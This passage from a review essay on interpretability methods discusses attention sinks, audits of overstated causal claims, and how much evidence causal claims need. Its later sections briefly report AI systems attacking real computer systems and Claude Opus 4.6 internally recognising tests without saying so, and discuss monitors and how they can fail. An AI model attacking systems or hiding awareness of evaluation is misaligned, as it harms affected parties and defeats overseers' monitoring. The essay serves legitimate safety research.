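$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t,$$

where $a_{ts}$ is the attention from token $t$ to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at token $t$'s attention output. If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token half their attention, their gradients reach it with a total weight of 500. In the models that Chen, Lin and Yao measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. RMSNorm divides the gradients passing back through it by roughly the size of its input. Massive activations would therefore shrink these gradients and keep training stable.

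One test of the gradient account reduced the gradients that flowed back through small value vectors, which sink tokens usually have, and left the forward computation unchanged. In models with 300 million parameters, massive activations became much smaller, but substantial sinks remained. This is strong evidence for the gradient account, because the forward pass alone does not explain the change.

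Gated attention can't be used to distinguish between the accounts because the gate affects both the forward and backward passes. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained 410-million-parameter models with and without a gate. The gate lowered average attention to the first token from 0.084 to 0.013, the relative size of that token's gradient from 25.4 to 5.7, and the largest activation from 320 to 67.

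When Sun and colleagues trained only on later positions, sinks became rarer but massive activations grew about tenfold. This is awkward for the gradient account, which can explain the growth only if the few remaining sinks attracted much stronger gradients. Measuring those gradients would show whether they did.

Massive activations could also have a role in both the forward and backward passes. To help settle this, researchers could combine the two most informative interventions by reducing the gradients at sink tokens, as Chen, Lin and Yao did, and capping activations at 100, the level at which Qiu, Huang and colleagues saw ungated training diverge. The cap should affect only the forward pass, since an ordinary cap also blocks gradients through the values it limits. If massive activations only regulate gradients, training should succeed, because the reduced gradients no longer need regulating.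 If training still diverges, while the same cap is harmless in a gated model, the large values are probably also needed in the forward pass.

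## What evidence should a causal claim about a mechanism rest on?

The statement "models don't need attention sinks" is well supported if it refers to the attention pattern, but poorly supported if it refers to the pattern's function. Three papers from 2026 propose ways to match causal claims to their evidence, and two of them also audit published work. The papers mostly concern trained models, but their proposals also apply to architectural tests.

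### Wording that goes further than the method

Joshi and colleagues sort questions about a model into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | Example | Typical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Does A go with B? | Activations in one layer predict whether the model refuses | Training a probe |
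| 2. Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Replacing those activations changes how often it refuses | Ablation, activation patching |
| 3. Counterfactual | In this case, would changing A have changed B? | On a prompt that tricked the model into complying, a given change would have made it refuse | Tests on individual prompts, tests of necessity |

They applied the levels to 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They gave each claim one level for its method and one for its wording, and a claim had a gap if its wording was at a higher level than its method. For example, a claim that a model "encodes" a concept (level 3) has a gap of two if the evidence comes from training a probe (level 1).

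Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. Typically, a one-level gap arose when researchers ran a patching experiment and wrote that they had found "the circuit", which can suggest that no other circuit does the same job. In papers on circuit discovery, an average of 64% of claims had a gap, compared with 35% in papers on practical applications.

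These figures depend heavily on who classifies the claims. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the original judgements, and the researchers checked 43 of them against the papers. When seven language models classified the same claims from the same instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. Agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the 0.6 threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

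The coding rules are also strict, counting a claim that a model "may encode" something the same as a claim that it does. Without the 12 claims whose gap came only from the word "the" or a conventional verb, the share falls to 47.0%. The rules put "encodes" at level 3, yet Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of level 1. They say the audit measures how readers could take the wording and should not count as evidence that the findings are wrong.

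The third level, counterfactual claims, doesn't fit neural networks neatly. An experimenter can run the same model on the same prompt with and without a component, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present, partly because researchers must specify what else stays fixed. For a single prompt in a trained model, though, the experimenter can specify this and run the comparison. It is much harder to find out whether another circuit could have performed the same function, or how training would have gone without this circuit.

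### Stating what the conclusion depends on

Lin and Liu focus on identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from a measurement. Suppose that ablating a head reduces copying. A researcher who concludes that the head performs copying has to assume, among other things, that the ablation did not disrupt some other component that copying needs.

They first audited ten well-known papers, chosen to cover several methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have falsified its causal claim, though three partly examined how sensitive their conclusions were. Five treated a score, such as how well a circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions linking the two, and three more did so in part.

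Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found none with a section on identification assumptions. They judged that between 19 and 26 substituted a score for a causal argument, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, so they would usually have missed a section in the main text, and finding none is weak evidence that none existed. The ten-paper audit did examine main texts, but it had a single coder and a hand-picked sample.

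The coders also agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of papers. Corrected for chance, that is a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu interpret the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding categories were unclear.

Their proposal does not depend on the exact counts. They want any paper that makes a causal claim to do five things:

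1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or an association.
2. Name the strategy for identifying the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, examine what happens if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For the smeared-key experiment, the claim would be that induction causes the jump in the in-context learning score, and the strategy would be to compare models with smeared and ordinary keys. The main assumption would be that smearing affects the score only through induction. One way to test it would be to blend in the key of a distant token. If the assumption failed, the experiment would still show that access to the previous token produces the jump, but not that induction does.

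A disclosure rule could lead researchers to paste the same paragraph into every paper. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and suggest that reviewers check whether the assumptions and tests are substantive. The fifth requirement is probably the hardest to meet with a stock paragraph, because the answer differs from one experiment to the next.

### A high score without an established cause

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many spots at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results in AI, where several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can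 produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights that have learned nothing.

A score measures how well an explanation fits or how much an intervention changed. To identify a cause, researchers also have to rule out other reasons for the score. For example, in *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models seldom mentioned the expert when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind their explanations nevertheless used the cue.

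The main test was for directions in the models' activations that corresponded to the option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions accounted for about 95% of the change in activations when the cue changed, even on questions not used to fit them. Editing the activations along these directions also changed the model's predictions at the start of the explanation more than editing along random directions with similar statistics did. Many researchers would conclude that the explanation used the cue.

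Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with the cue labels scrambled, so that the fitted directions could not represent which option the expert had named. Editing along these directions still produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect was therefore not specific to the cue, which the comparison with random directions had failed to show. In Qwen3-8B, the fit was even better, at 97%, but replacing the activation along the fitted direction moved the predictions only about 0.01% as far as changing the cue did.

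Before looking at the test data, Eftekharizadeh had fixed the conditions for a positive result. One was a limit on the ratio

$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|},$$

where $\theta$ is the effect of the real direction and $\theta_0$ the effect of the control. The upper end of the 95% interval for $R$ had to be below 0.5. The real effect also had to be distinguishable from zero, and the control's effect had to be small compared with the effect of changing the cue. None of the three main models met all the conditions.

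The limit of 0.5 is a matter of judgement, and the interventions changed only one direction at one position, so the explanation might still depend on the cue in some other way. Eftekharizadeh therefore reports the causal claim as "not established" rather than false. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the conditions on one measure, but its real and control edits differed in size, and changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain. Eftekharizadeh reports these problems alongside the positive result instead of revising the conditions.

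### Matching the evidence to the claim

"The circuit causes the capability" can mean four different things, and each needs a different experiment. The three levels don't distinguish between them.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model uses the mechanism | Ablation and patching in that model, with similar components and unrelated tasks as controls | The capability is unaffected when every copy of the mechanism is gone |
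| The mechanism had to form for the capability to be learned | A training-time intervention that prevents the mechanism, with a control that disturbs training as much | The capability develops without it |
| Every model of this kind needs the mechanism | A proof that covers the whole class, or consistent failure in several architectures that lack the mechanism for different reasons | One model of this kind has the capability without the mechanism |
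| Having the mechanism is enough | Supplying the mechanism to models that lack it, with a sham change as a control | The mechanism works but the capability does not appear |

Adding evidence for one claim does not provide evidence for the next. For example, no number of careful ablations of one finished model would test the second claim. No single kind of experiment suits every claim, not even the ablation that Olsson and colleagues graded highest.

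Although the third claim is the easiest to refute, it is the hardest to support. A proof can settle it, but only for models that satisfy the proof's assumptions. For example, the lower bound on one-layer transformers does not rule out induction in every one-layer model that people train. Without a proof, researchers can only check that each architecture they test without the mechanism fails. These architectures should differ in as many other ways as possible, so that no other shared defect can explain the failures.

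For the fourth claim, researchers have to check that the mechanism they supplied works. A head can have the right attention pattern without the model using its output, and the capability may fail to appear for that reason alone. Whether a mechanism is enough also depends on the rest of the model. Smeared keys let a one-layer transformer perform induction only because training also gave it suitable queries, values and output weights.

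### A checklist for an architectural test

An architectural test of a mechanism should include six things:

1. A prediction stated in advance, including the result that would count against it.
2. Proof that the mechanism changed, from a measurement in both the modified and the ordinary model.
3. A matched control, with the same size, training and tuning, that leaves the mechanism alone.
4. Several seeds for every version of the model.
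5. A measure of the capability that does not simply measure the mechanism again.
6. Ablation of the mechanism within the modified model, to see how much of the gain depends on it.

Researchers should predict the size of the effect as well as its direction. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into one set for developing the method, one for fixing the remaining choices and one for a single final test. Researchers who train models could do much the same with seeds, using a few to choose the architecture's settings and the learning rate, then running the final comparison on fresh seeds without changing anything.

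The ratio $R$ can also be adapted to a sham modification. Suppose an ordinary model scores 20 on a set of few-shot tasks, a model with smeared keys scores 30, and a model whose keys blend in a distant token scores 23. The sham then accounts for

$$R = \frac{23 - 20}{30 - 20} = 0.3$$

of the gain. If the 95% interval across seeds ran from 0.1 to 0.7, the result would fail Eftekharizadeh's limit even though the estimate itself is below 0.5. The researchers would need more seeds before they could say that most of the gain was specific to the previous token.

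A simple calculation shows how quickly extra seeds help. Suppose researchers train $n$ ordinary and $n$ modified models, and every modified model scores higher than every ordinary one. If the change made no difference, the probability of this would be

$$\frac{1}{\binom{2n}{n}},$$

which is 1 in 2 for one seed, 1 in 20 for three and 1 in 252 for five. One run of each version can therefore tell researchers almost nothing about a small difference. It can be more informative when the change is a qualitative one that seeds rarely produce, such as the phase change in the one-layer smeared-key model.

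The second and sixth items are easy to confuse. Measuring the mechanism in both models shows whether the architectural change affected it, while ablating the mechanism in the modified model shows whether that model's capability depends on it. Without both, researchers may be unable to attribute a gain to the mechanism, as with KV shifting.

Among the experiments on induction heads, HAPAX comes closest to meeting every item on the list, although it changed the loss rather than the architecture. It falls short most clearly on the third item, because the control run ended too early to test few-shot learning.

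### How much should researchers demand?

Gathering all the evidence on the list is expensive. Allen-Zhu paid roughly \$100,000 for each run with 8 billion parameters, so training an ordinary, a modified and a sham version with five seeds each would cost about \$1.5 million. The largest commercial models cost far more to train, and most researchers have no access to their training data. If every causal claim needed this much evidence, researchers could make almost no causal claims about the models that matter most for safety.

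Some researchers argue that a full causal account is often unnecessary. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now tries to solve specific safety problems directly and measures progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda pointed to work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a simple difference between activations proved useful without a near-complete account of the model.

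Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made a similar change. Its interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would focus on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of misbehaviour. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways, including by attacking real computer systems, and the company needs to find out why.

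Natural language autoencoders are a tool that can be useful without a causal account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. When they used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its output never mentioned this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

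Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of tests does not guarantee success elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on data unlike their training data. A tool can pass a test for a reason that doesn't hold in actual use, so a test supports broader conclusions only if it rules out such reasons. Lin and Liu ask less of practical researchers, because their disclosure rule applies only to papers that make causal claims. A paper that reports how often a monitor catches bad behaviour doesn't have to explain what causes that behaviour.

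The two sides agree more than this suggests. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research orientations with different goals and trade-offs, and a single team can pursue both. Lindsey's team, for example, wants to monitor models, which requires reliable prediction, and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, which is a causal question. If investigators blame the wrong part of training, developers may change that part and leave the real cause in place.

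A causal account adds little to a monitoring tool if researchers have enough realistic examples to measure how often the tool fails. If the behaviour is rare, or the next model has a different architecture, they need some reason to expect the tool to keep working. Suppose a monitor treats heavy attention to the first token as a sign that an attention head is inactive. It might work on every ordinary transformer but fail on one with gated attention, where a head can be inactive without attending to that token. More tests on ordinary transformers would not reveal the problem, but researchers could predict it from the gating experiments, which did not need the largest models.
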